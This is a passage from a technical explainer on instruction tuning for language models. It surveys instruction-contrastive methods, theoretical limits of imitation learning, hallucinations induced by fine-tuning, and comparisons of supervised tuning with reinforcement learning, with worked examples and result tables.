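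But both exact formulas equal the same probability, because both orders condition on the same instruction and input. They seem to differ only because of what the approximations drop. Suppose a dataset has two German sentences, each with an English and a French translation, and all four combinations are equally common. For "The house is old.", p(y) is 1/4 and every bracketed factor equals 2, so both formulas give 1/4 × 2 × 2 = 1. Dropping the first factor gives 1/2 in both cases. That factor reflects the match between the German sentence and its translation when the instruction comes last, and the fact that an English response makes a request for English more likely when the instruction comes first. Neither factor is close to 1 in translation data, so the derivation doesn't explain the results.

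The architecture explains this better. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the model can process the German sentence in light of the request only if the instruction comes first. Putting the instruction last places it closer to the response, and attention tends to favor nearby text. In Liu and colleagues' attention maps for a tuned BLOOMZ model, response positions attend more to the instruction when it comes last. Since the gradient that reaches a prompt token is proportional to the attention it receives, this order could also strengthen the learning signal.

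Reordering can't make an instruction informative, however, so for the German sentences the benefit must come from the base model's existing tendency to act on a nearby request. That would explain why the benefit varies so much. When Zan and colleagues tried this order with LLaMA 2, the wrong-language rate fell from 90.8 to 4.0 percent for German to French, but only from 99.3 to 87.4 percent for French to German. With LLaMA 3 on the Dutch, Italian and Romanian data, moving the instruction scored slightly higher than the penalty, at 16.1 BLEU against 15.9.

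### Predicting the instruction from the answer

A model can predict the instruction from the input and an answer, instead of the answer from the instruction. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners*, trained models this way on 20 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. To answer a new question, the model tries each possible answer and picks the one that makes the instruction most probable.

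In this method the instruction comes after the answer, so the loss on the instruction can depend on whether the two match, unlike an ordinary prompt loss. The first version still failed because the model learned to predict the instruction from the input without using the answer. Given a movie review, for example, it could predict the instruction to judge whether the review was positive, whatever the answer was.

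Mutual information explains why reversing the prediction was not enough. It is symmetric:

I(s; y | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | s, x) = H(s | x) − H(s | x, y)

The answer therefore helps predict the instruction exactly as much, on average, as the instruction helps predict the answer. If the input already reveals the instruction, training the model to predict either one from the other doesn't reward it for learning how the two are connected. Ye and colleagues solved this by adding an unlikelihood loss that makes the instruction less probable after a wrong answer. The wrong answers gave the model negative examples to contrast with the correct ones, as in the translation experiments.

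They compared the method with ordinary training on the same 20 datasets and with T0, which had used more datasets and about 20 times as much training. The scores are averages over unseen tasks:

| Model | 14 BIG-bench tasks | 14 other English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| T0, 3B | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| Ordinary training, 3B | 43.8 | 52.5 |
| Flipped learning, 3B | 48.6 | 55.7 |
| T0, 11B | 46.8 | 57.5 |
| Flipped learning, 11B | 55.2 | 59.2 |

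The fairest comparison is with ordinary training, over which flipped learning gained 4.8 and 3.2 points. Much of the advantage seems to come from handling unfamiliar answer words. On RTE, a task with the familiar answers "yes" and "no", ordinary training scored 72.8 and flipped learning 71.0. When Ye and colleagues replaced such answers with synonyms like "agree" and "disagree", flipped learning scored 8 to 16 points higher than ordinary training on three unseen tasks. A model that only reads the answer is less likely to favor words it has often produced.

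These gains therefore don't show that the model understands instructions better in general. The method also needs a list of possible answers and a way to separate the instruction from the input. It can't write an essay, although it could choose among several supplied by another model.

### Comparing two instructions

Preference training can apply the same contrast to open-ended responses. Direct preference optimization normally compares two responses to one instruction. *IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses two instructions that differ in some constraints, and a response written for each. For example, one instruction asks for a formal letter and the other for an informal one. The method compares the two matching instruction-response pairs with the two mismatched ones.

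Let rᵢⱼ be β log [p(yⱼ | sᵢ) / p_ref(yⱼ | sᵢ)], where p_ref is the model before preference training and β is a scaling constant. It measures how much training has raised the probability of response *j* after instruction *i*. Zhang and colleagues write their loss with eight such terms, but it simplifies to:

L = −log σ(r₁₁ + r₂₂ − r₁₂ − r₂₁)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the simplified form, equal increases in r₁₁ and r₂₁ cancel, so making the formal letter more probable after both instructions doesn't by itself lower the loss. The loss falls only if the formal letter gains more after the request for formality than after the other request. This method rewards the connection between instruction and response more directly than the others here.

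Zhang and colleagues built a collection of 119,345 training instructions, with an average of 4.4 constraints each, and tested the method on Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On new instructions from the same collection, the method improved on supervised tuning by 8.15 percent and on direct preference optimization by 2.18 percent. On three other benchmarks, it improved on supervised tuning by an average of 5.91 percent and on direct preference optimization by an average of 2.83 percent.

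The gains over direct preference optimization are modest, perhaps because the two losses are so similar. Direct preference optimization could use the same data as two ordinary preference pairs, one for each instruction, with the other instruction's response as the worse one. Its loss would contain the same four quantities, but it would apply the logistic function to r₁₁ − r₁₂ and r₂₂ − r₂₁ separately instead of to their sum. The paired data may therefore matter more than the new loss.

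### Responses that suit both instructions

All these methods treat the mismatched response as wrong, but it may not be. If one instruction sets a limit of 200 words and the other a limit of 100, a 90-word essay satisfies both. Training the model to avoid that essay after the 200-word instruction would teach it that an acceptable response is wrong.

The translation penalty has this problem too. Zan and colleagues choose the wrong instruction at random from the other translation directions. In the second experiment, a Romanian sentence with an English translation has five possible wrong instructions, and two of them, Dutch to English and Italian to English, are also for translation into English. If all directions are equally common, the loss penalizes a response in the requested language in about a fifth of the altered examples. The instruction in these examples misstates the source language,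 but a user who made that mistake would probably still want the English translation. Even when the requested language differs, the response can share names and numbers with a correct translation, and the loss penalizes those as well.

The results suggest that this did little harm in translation, where most pairs of languages have few words in common. It is also easy to avoid. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023), which used the same kind of penalty in a translation model that marks languages with tags, replaced only the target language's tag, and always with a third language.

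With general instructions, the overlap is harder to control. *MuSC* (2025) creates the worse response by deleting constraints from an instruction and answering what remains. A response written without a word limit can still be short enough, so deleting the limit doesn't guarantee a violation. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) instead starts from existing responses and reverses the constraints they violate. If a response has 250 words and the limit was 200, the method can change the instruction to ask for more than 200. The response is now a correct example for the new instruction, and the training data cover both the original constraint and its opposite.

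Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, deal with the overlap explicitly. They ask a language model to change one constraint so that the acceptable responses to the two instructions have a chosen relationship:

| Relationship | Original constraint | Changed constraint |
|---|---|---|
| One set contains the other | at most 200 words | at most 100 words |
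| The sets partly overlap | at most 200 words | at least 100 words |
| The sets are disjoint | at most 200 words | more than 200 words |

The constraints in the table are illustrations. A response that satisfies both instructions can be the better one in a preference pair, but never the worse one. In the second row, a 150-word essay satisfies both instructions. For the original instruction, the method would pair it as the better response with a 300-word essay, which satisfies only the changed instruction. To check which instructions a response satisfies, the method generates a small program for each constraint.

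Li and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5 7B on pairs built from 433 IFEval prompts and tested it on the remaining 108. The share of responses that met every constraint rose from 71.2 to 90.7 percent, compared with 75.7 percent for preference pairs made by ordinary sampling and checking. Leaving out any one relationship lowered the score to between 82.9 and 85.9 percent, a drop of only five to eight prompts. The drop was largest for disjoint sets.

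On IFBench, a harder test with different constraints, the same model improved from 26.5 to 32.0 percent. AutoIF, an earlier method that also checks responses with generated programs, scored only slightly less, at 31.3 percent. Much of the large gain on IFEval may therefore come from practice with that benchmark's types of constraint. The checking programs also limit the training data to constraints that code can verify, such as length and format but not tone. The score still rose from 50.9 to 55.4 percent on FollowBench, which includes constraints on style and content.

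### Measuring each constraint's effect

A method can also avoid labeling a response as right or wrong for an instruction, and measure how much each constraint changes its probability. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, do this with a teacher, a second model whose weights stay fixed. The model in training, or student, writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability of each token. It does so once with the full instruction and once more for each constraint, with that constraint removed:

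δᵢ(t) = log p(yₜ | all constraints) − log p(yₜ | all constraints except i)

δ is the instruction term from the earlier split of the log-probability, applied to one constraint and one token. Suppose that after 190 words, a 200-word limit raises the teacher's probability of the end marker from 0.1 to 0.5. Then δ for that constraint is ln 5, or about 1.61. The method adds up the values for all constraints, clips the sum to between −5 and 5, doubles it, and adds it to the usual reward for matching the teacher. If a token is equally likely with and without a constraint, δ is zero, so the method doesn't penalize text that suits both versions of the instruction.

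The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.3 | 59.4 |
| Supervised tuning on the teacher's responses | 44.9 | 61.3 |
| Usual distillation on the student's responses | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| With the constraint reward | 51.4 | 64.3 |
| Teacher | 57.8 | 62.8 |

Zheng and colleagues used three of the seven benchmarks to choose the method's settings. On the other four, the smaller model averaged 45.7 with the constraint reward, compared with 42.6 with standard distillation. The larger model averaged 62.6 with the reward, compared with 61.1 with standard distillation, but this was only 0.1 points above the best competing version of distillation.

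The method also worked, though less well, when the teacher was a copy of the student from before training. With this teacher, Qwen3 4B improved from 59.4 to 61.9. A copy adds no new knowledge, so the gain has to come from strengthening the model's existing dependence on constraints.

### Contrasting instructions without retraining

*Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) makes the same comparison while the model generates text, without changing its weights. It computes the next-token scores twice, once with the real instruction and once with a misleading or missing one. It then subtracts 0.3 times the second set of scores from the first and chooses the token with the highest result.

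Suppose a model is instructed to translate into French but gives "The" a score of 2.0 and "La" a score of 1.5. Without the instruction, the scores are 4.0 and 1.0. Subtracting 0.3 times these scores from the first pair gives "The" 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 and "La" 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, so the model begins in French. If the instruction makes no difference to the scores, the subtraction multiplies them all by 0.7, which leaves their order unchanged.

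The most effective contrast used the instruction "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked". On 119 unseen tasks, it raised the ROUGE-L scores of four models tuned on similar tasks by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Alpaca's score rose much more, from 23.6 to 31.4, but leaving the instruction out of the second computation was enough to reach 31.2. Scores fell on some kinds of task, such as word analogies, where one 7-billion-weight model dropped from 43.3 to 34.6.

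Zan and colleagues tested a related method that contrasts target languages during translation. With LLaMA 2 in the first experiment, it lowered the wrong-language rate from 29.9 to 22.5 percent, but the translation score also fell, from 19.2 to 12.8 BLEU. Writing the request in the target language worked better for this model, with a wrong-language rate of 8.8 percent and a score of 24.1 BLEU. But for LLaMA 3, writing the request in the target language raised the wrong-language rate from 19.9 to 22.5 percent. Both methods are easy to try on a model that is already trained, but they need testing for each model and task.

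### Costs and alternatives

The methods differ in whether the developer pays during training or the user pays with every request:

| Method | Extra work in training | Extra work in use |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction after the input | none | none |
| Penalty under a wrong instruction | a second pass per example in a short extra stage | none |
| Flipped learning | a second pass with a wrong answer | one pass per possible answer |
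| Preferences over two instructions | a second instruction and response, and four combinations to score | none |
| Removing one constraint at a time | one more teacher pass per constraint | none |
| Contrasting instructions while writing | none | a second computation for every token |

For preference pairs, producing the data is likely to take more resources than the computation, because someone or something has to establish which responses satisfy which instructions. In Zheng and colleagues' method, an instruction with five constraints needs six teacher passes, but the student writes only one response, and scoring existing text is much faster than generating it.

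Training on more varied data with the ordinary loss can achieve part of the same effect. Zan and colleagues added Alpaca's 52,000 general examples to the Dutch, Italian and Romanian translations, and LLaMA 2's wrong-language rate fell from 65.0 to 26.3 percent, even though they had not added these examples to teach the missing directions. Adding the penalty as well lowered the rate to 3.1 percent. A developer who has correct responses to several requests about the same input can train on them directly, without having to decide which responses to penalize.

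## What imitating a given response cannot teach

Even a tuned model that makes full use of its instructions has learned only to write what the demonstrator (the person or model that supplied the training responses) would probably have written. That isn't always the same as answering well, because a request can have good answers that the demonstrator never gave, and the demonstrator may know things that the model does not.

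### What maximum likelihood guarantees

Averaged over the demonstrator's responses, the response loss splits into two parts:

average loss = H(y | s, x) + KL(demonstrator ‖ model)

The entropy H depends only on the demonstrator. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the demonstrator's, and it is zero only when the two give every response the same probability. The loss is therefore lowest when the model copies the demonstrator's distribution exactly, including the mistakes. If contractors answer 5 percent of questions wrongly, a model that matches their distribution exactly will too.

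Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, give a guarantee for limited data that builds on Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* It assumes that the demonstrator belongs to a finite class Π of candidate models, and that each answer has a score from 0 to 1. If the demonstrator always gives a best possible answer, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a model trained on *m* examples falls short of the demonstrator's average score by at most:

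6 ln(2|Π|/δ) / m

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.006. If the demonstrator sometimes answers badly, the bound is the square root of 0.006, or about 0.08.

The difficulty is the assumption that Π is small and contains the demonstrator. Such a class has to describe both which answers are right and which of them this demonstrator prefers, down to the wording.

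### Many correct answers, one demonstration

The cuckoo question has other correct answers, since cowbirds also lay their eggs in other birds' nests. A model that answered "The common cuckoo" half the time and "A cowbird" the other half would always be right. Its loss on the training example would still be 0.69 nats, and training would reduce the loss by making "A cowbird" less probable.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a user with a math problem needs one correct solution, not a sample from an expert's distribution over millions of correct solutions. They therefore ask when a learner can score as well as the demonstrator without copying it. In their setup, each training prompt comes with one correct answer, and the learner is not told which other answers would also be correct.

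The usual assumption is that the demonstrator belongs to a small known class, while the rule for what counts as correct can be anything. The alternative is to assume that the rule belongs to a small known class and let the demonstrator choose among the correct answers in any way.

When demonstrators are always correct, assuming a small class of rules for correctness is strictly weaker than assuming a small class of demonstrators. A small class of demonstrators can be turned into an equally small class of rules by counting as correct whatever each demonstrator might say. Converting rules into demonstrators makes the class much larger. For example, a single rule might allow 5 correct answers to each of 10 prompts. A demonstrator who picks evenly among some subset of the correct answers has 31 possible subsets per prompt, so this one rule allows 31¹⁰, or about 800 trillion, possible demonstrators.

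Two rules and two answers are enough to show how maximum likelihood can fail. For example, a set of prompts might ask for a temperature. Rule A accepts only Celsius, while rule B accepts either Celsius or Fahrenheit. Rule A is the true one, so every demonstration uses Celsius, but these demonstrations also fit rule B.

Suppose we maximize the likelihood over all models whose every answer is correct under one of the rules. On the training prompts, the best model gives the demonstrated Celsius answers with probability 1. New prompts contribute nothing to the loss, so the likelihood does not depend on how the model answers them. A model that writes Celsius for every training prompt and Fahrenheit for every other prompt therefore has the highest possible likelihood. If nearly all test prompts are new, this model is nearly always wrong, however many examples it trained on. Other models are always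 right, but maximizing the likelihood does not favor them because their likelihood is the same.

Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can also fail with a smaller class of models, one per rule, each picking evenly among the answers its rule accepts. For example, suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers and a false rule accepts 100, with one answer in common, and the demonstrator always gives that one. The model for the false rule gives it a probability of 1/100, while the model for the true rule gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood then picks the false rule for any amount of data, and the resulting model is right 1 percent of the time.

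### Voting among rules

The alternative learner keeps a weight for every rule, starting at 1. For each prompt, it gives the answer with the largest total weight among the rules that accept it. It then sees the demonstration and updates the weights:

- If a rule rejects the demonstrated answer, its weight becomes zero.
- If a rule accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own answer, its weight doubles.
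- Otherwise the weight stays the same.

In the temperature example, both rules accept Celsius and only one accepts Fahrenheit, so the learner writes Celsius from the start and never makes a mistake.

Doubling works even though the learner never finds out whether its own answer was wrong, because the total weight can't grow. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the rules that lose their weight had at least as much as the rules that double. The total starts at |R|, the number of rules, so the true rule's weight can never exceed |R|. Every real mistake doubles that weight, so after *M* mistakes, 2ᴹ ≤ |R|. With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes on any sequence of prompts. A plain majority vote among the surviving rules can make mistakes in proportion to the number of rules.

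For ordinary training data, the method runs through the examples once, saving the learner's state at each step, and answers each new prompt from one of these states chosen at random. With correct demonstrations, its shortfall shrinks in proportion to ln |*R*| / *m*. A softer update handles demonstrators who make mistakes, but the shortfall may then shrink only in proportion to 1/√*m*.

A learner can avoid that slower rate if it may return several responses and is scored on the best one, for example when a program tests several pieces of code. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies this setting with only one demonstration per training prompt, from a demonstrator of any quality. To come within ε of the demonstrator's score, a learner that returns one response can need on the order of 1/ε² examples, while one that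 returns two or more needs on the order of 1/ε.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one of which is right, and the demonstrator gives the right one 52 percent of the time. A learner that can return only one answer has to work out which is more common, and with so small a difference that takes thousands of examples. If it can return both answers, it needs no examples. Allowing more responses also reduces the effect of the number of rules, |R|, on the number of examples needed, from ln |R| to ln |R| / ln k for *k* responses. That reduction can disappear if the learner has to do well under every rule at once.

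### How far the theorems reach

The failures above are worst cases. Training does constrain what a pretrained network does on new prompts, because the same weights produce its answers to old and new ones. A model that learns to write Celsius for a thousand cities will almost certainly write Celsius for the next one. The base model also already encodes a lot about what a correct answer looks like. The theorems show that likelihood alone doesn't guarantee this generalization, but they don't imply that it will fail.

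The positive guarantee is just as far from practice. A model with 7 billion 32-bit weights has up to 2 to the power of 224 billion possible settings. If Π contains all of them, the bound of 6 ln(2|Π|/δ)/m rules nothing out until it falls below 1, which takes more than 900 billion examples, while Alpaca had 52,000. Counting every setting greatly overstates the choice, because tuning moves the weights only a little from their pretrained values, but the theorem doesn't take a good starting point into account.

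The alternative learner also cannot be run on a language model in its current form, because it stores a weight for every rule and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open which class of rules would suit a pretrained model and whether a less demanding approximation would beat ordinary tuning.

### Continuing from its own text

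Because of teacher forcing, a model that makes a mistake while writing a response reaches a context unlike any in its training data, where further mistakes may be more likely.

The older theory of imitation learning, which dates from work on robots and self-driving cars, was pessimistic about this. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 0.1 percent of tokens. If it recovers at once, a 1,000-token response contains one bad token on average. If it never recovers, every token from the first mistake on is bad, for an average of about 368. In a 2,000-token response, the average is about 1,136, so doubling the length roughly triples the number of bad tokens. In the worst case, that number grows with the square of the length.

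Foster and colleagues showed that this is too pessimistic for the log loss. The token losses add up to the negative log-probability of the whole response, so maximum likelihood fits the distribution of whole responses, and the guarantee given earlier applies to them. That guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the response, as long as the total score stays between fixed limits and the same weights produce every token. In experiments on simulated walking and an Atari game, copies trained with this loss did no worse over longer runs. Results for text generation mostly agreed but were less clear.

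This guarantee also requires the class of models to contain the demonstrator. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when it doesn't, as when a small model imitates a large one. If the closest model in the class differs from the demonstrator by ε², in a standard measure of distance between distributions, maximum likelihood can choose a model that differs by about ε² times the response's length in tokens. With ε² = 0.0001 and 1,000 tokens, the difference could be around 0.1, ignoring constants. Any loss that adds up separate terms for each token has this problem in the worst case. A different kind of estimator avoids it in principle, but computing it is impractical.

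Experiments confirm that models do worse after their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and colleagues, tested models on a long series of simple steps, each with a dictionary lookup and an addition to a running sum. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), accuracy per step fell over time, earlier errors in the context caused further errors, and larger models were no less affected. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma3 12B a good deal, but this works only if the task doesn't need older turns. Asking models to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

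When the models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, earlier errors no longer caused new ones. So predicting one token at a time doesn't inevitably cause this weakness. Teacher forcing may not be the only cause. A text that already contains several wrong sums is more likely than most to contain another, and a model that has learned this from pretraining will predict more errors accordingly.

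*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) looked at the mismatch more directly, in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tuned on responses from a much larger one. The small model's next-token predictions differed between its own text and the teacher's text. Part of this difference must come from the texts themselves, which diverge as they get longer, so the difference doesn't measure how many errors the model makes.

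The classic remedy is to let the learner act and have an expert show what the learner should have done at each step. For language models, a teacher model can score the tokens of the student's own response, as in the distillation method that Zheng and colleagues extended. But *Backtracking When It Strays* found that the teacher's predictions also drift as more of the student's text enters its context, so its corrections may become less reliable in long responses.

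### Facts the model does not know

A demonstrator can also write an answer that the model cannot know. Suppose the prompt asks when an obscure company was founded and the response is "1911". Before training, the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.6 and divides the remaining 0.4 equally among 100 possible years. The loss on "1911" is −ln 0.004, or 5.52 nats.

Training can reduce this loss by storing the date or by moving probability from "I don't know" to all the years. If the model gives each year a probability of 0.01, the loss falls to 4.61 nats, although the model has learned nothing about the company. Storing a date helps with only one question, but moving probability to years lowers the loss on every question of this kind, so training encourages the model to guess.

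In a controlled experiment in 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that a larger share of new knowledge in the tuning data made models more likely to state falsehoods, according to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). The same paper describes a study by Kang and colleagues, in which tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar questions in the tuning data. A model will therefore write confident dates if those responses are confident dates, but it should learn to admit ignorance if they do so.

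Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt the controlled experiment with newer models. They asked each model the same factual questions many times. A fact counted as known if the model always got it right and unknown if it never did. They then tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts it had known before. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B after tuning:

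| What the tuning changed | Unknown facts in training | Known facts in training | Known facts not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | not included | 99.9% | 95.8% |

In the first row, accuracy on the facts left out of training rose to 93 percent as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it memorized the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training data contained no unknown facts. Training only the attention weights mostly prevented the model from learning new facts and so protected the old ones. When the goal is to learn the new facts, the model can instead be penalized for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new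 facts.

Kaplan and colleagues then asked whether the model had learned to guess or whether new facts had damaged old ones. They trained it to name the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with random codes. Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on random codes never lowered it by more than 4. Both sets trained the model to answer questions whose answers it couldn't have known, so learned guessing doesn't explain the difference. New facts seem to overwrite old ones about things with similar names.

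This is convincing evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing. Kaplan and colleagues counted an error only if the model had answered the question correctly before tuning, so their measure would not show whether the model had become more willing to guess at questions it never knew.

Ordinary instruction data does less damage. After tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples, the same model's accuracy on known facts was 2.6 points below where it had started and 7.4 points below the highest value seen in any run. With the penalty on changed predictions, accuracy ended 3.1 points above its starting value. The penalty also slightly improved the model's AlpacaEval score.

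### No examples of what to avoid

The response loss includes only text that the model should write. Other responses become less probable only because probabilities have to add up to 1, so the loss does not distinguish a correct alternative from a harmful one.

Suppose the model begins its answer to the cuckoo question with one of three tokens. "The" leads to "The common cuckoo", "A" leads to "A cowbird", and "Penguins" leads to a wrong answer. The table shows how strongly a training step pushes each token's score up or down, first when the model imitates "The common cuckoo", and then when training raises the average reward and every correct answer earns a reward of 1:

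| First token | Probability | Imitating the demonstration | Rewarding any correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| "A" | 0.3 | −0.30 | +0.06 |
| "Penguins" | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.16 |

Imitation pushes the correct "A" down harder than the wrong "Penguins" because "A" was more probable. Training on the reward instead pushes each token by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.8. This raises both correct answers and lowers only the wrong one.

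*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes supervised tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on whether the model reproduces the demonstration. The answers "A cowbird" and "Penguins" both get zero reward because neither reproduces it.

Adding more good responses helps with the first problem, since "A cowbird" might be among them, but it doesn't show the model which of its own likely mistakes are serious. A refusal in the training data shows the model that it should refuse a certain request, but not which parts of a compliant response would have been dangerous. The penalties and preference pairs in the previous section supply some of this information, as does any method that scores the model's own attempts.

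### Turning the demonstration into a reward

Scoring attempts normally requires a person, a reward model or an automatic check. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) uses the ordinary supervised response instead. The model makes eight attempts at each prompt. An embedding model turns each attempt and the supervised response into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two lists, so an attempt can earn a high reward even if its wording differs from the supervised response. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of the more similar attempts and lowers that of the less similar ones. A penalty discourages long repeated passages.

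They tuned three base models on 100,000 examples from each of two instruction datasets. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on IFEval, using the larger of two embedding models for the reward:

| Model and data | AlpacaEval, supervised | AlpacaEval, RLSR | AlpacaEval, both in turn | IFEval, supervised | IFEval, RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TULU | 4.1 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 58.4 | 13.7 |
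| Llama 3.1 8B, INFINITY | 14.9 | 10.8 | 30.5 | 46.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TULU | 8.3 | 14.2 | 17.5 | 56.7 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, INFINITY | 21.0 | 30.4 | 31.9 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, TULU | 14.1 | 20.1 | 20.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, INFINITY | 37.1 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 64.3 | 66.8 |

RLSR won on AlpacaEval in five of six cases, and supervised tuning followed by RLSR did best in all six. Wang, Wong and Belkin emphasize the result with the smaller embedding model, where RLSR raised Qwen2.5 7B on INFINITY from 21.0 to 26.3 percent.

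The IFEval scores contradict the paper's general claim that RLSR is better at instruction following. On TULU, RLSR scored lower than supervised tuning for all three models, and Llama ended up below its untuned score of 18.0. This is probably because the reward compares embeddings. "The common cuckoo" and "It is the common cuckoo" mean nearly the same thing, so their embeddings should be very similar, but only the first meets a three-word limit. Supervised tuning scores every token, including the end marker, so it can teach limits that a measure of meaning would miss. That may also be why combining the two methods works so well, raising IFEval scores on TULU to 65.8, 67.5 and 81.5.

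Some of the AlpacaEval gain depends on the correction for length. For Qwen2.5 32B on TULU, RLSR's responses were 28 percent shorter than those from supervised tuning, and its uncorrected win rate was slightly lower, at 10.4 percent against 10.9. The comparison also used different software and learning rates for the two methods, and RLSR needs much more computation because the model has to generate responses during training.

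RLSR gives the model negative examples, but it still compares every attempt with a single demonstration, so "A cowbird" would probably get a lower reward than "The common cuckoo", and perhaps a lower reward than a false statement about cuckoos.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

When a program can check answers, every correct answer can receive the same reward. In a much-cited comparison on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, Chu and colleagues (2025) concluded that supervised tuning memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found reinforcement learning consistently better for translating legal texts, and cites a medical study in which reinforcement learning was 8 points more accurate on questions unlike the training data.

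Other researchers doubt that these comparisons tested imitation fairly. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written-out reasoning, and that training in another prominent comparison was relatively short. Many studies also measure whether tuning damages old abilities, which is a different question from whether new ones generalize.

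Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest defense of imitation in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on math problems and tested it on math and twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on math and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other tasks. Supervised tuning on one correct solution per problem did about as well on math but worse on the other tasks.

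In that comparison, reinforcement learning had eight attempts per problem, while supervised tuning had only one solution. When Hou and colleagues gave supervised tuning as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, most of the gap closed. Adding 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to match the total number of attempts, closed the rest. Hou and colleagues suggest that imitating wrong solutions helps because many of the intermediate steps in them are still correct.

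Training on solutions from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning worked better than training on solutions from Qwen3 14B, even though Qwen3 14B is the stronger model. With the full number of attempts, training on a mixture of 90 percent reinforcement-learned model solutions and 10 percent Qwen3 14B solutions generalized better than reinforcement learning.

This shows that the maximum-likelihood loss can produce broad generalization from the right data. But most of the best data came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that imitation can replace reinforcement learning.

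Some of the low scores also look more like formatting failures than reasoning failures. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model tuned on single solutions from Qwen3 14B scored 1.1 percent, far below random guessing, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7. On another benchmark, C-Eval, scores fell from 47.8 to 28.2 and then rose to 52.9 as the share of Qwen3 solutions increased from 30 to 50 to 70 percent. Averages that include such results measure generalization only roughly.

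Hou and colleagues suggest that the number of solutions matters because a problem can have more than one correct answer. They used a language model to label the methods in the solutions and found 138, many of them rare. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models tuned on these datasets used those methods more often, and successfully, in other subjects. In a simplified mathematical model, supervised tuning learns each method according to how often it appears, while reinforcement learning rewards all correct methods and learns them equally. Supervised tuning then fails on new problems that need a rare method, unless the data include enough examples of it.

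*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* reports that the usual order, supervised tuning followed by reinforcement learning, typically gives the best results when a reliable reward is available. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports more mixed results. In one study it covers, supervised tuning helped later reinforcement learning mainly when the base model was weak, and could do harm when it was already strong.

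## How the log loss weights response tokens, and alternatives

The log loss gives the most weight to the response tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Such a token may be what the model needs to learn, a mistake, or a wording choice that hardly matters. Several newer losses therefore weight these tokens differently, and their results depend heavily on what the base model learned in pretraining.

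### The push on each token

A token's logit is its score before conversion into a probability. Raising the correct token's logit slightly raises its probability *p* at a rate of p(1 − p). For any loss f(p), the gradient on that logit therefore has this size:

−f′(p) × p(1 − p)

For the log loss, −f′(p) is 1/p, which cancels the *p* and leaves a size of 1 − p. For the simpler loss −p, where minimizing the loss maximizes the probability itself, −f′(p) is 1, so the size is p(1 − p).

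| Probability of the correct token | Log loss, 1 − p | Loss −p, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

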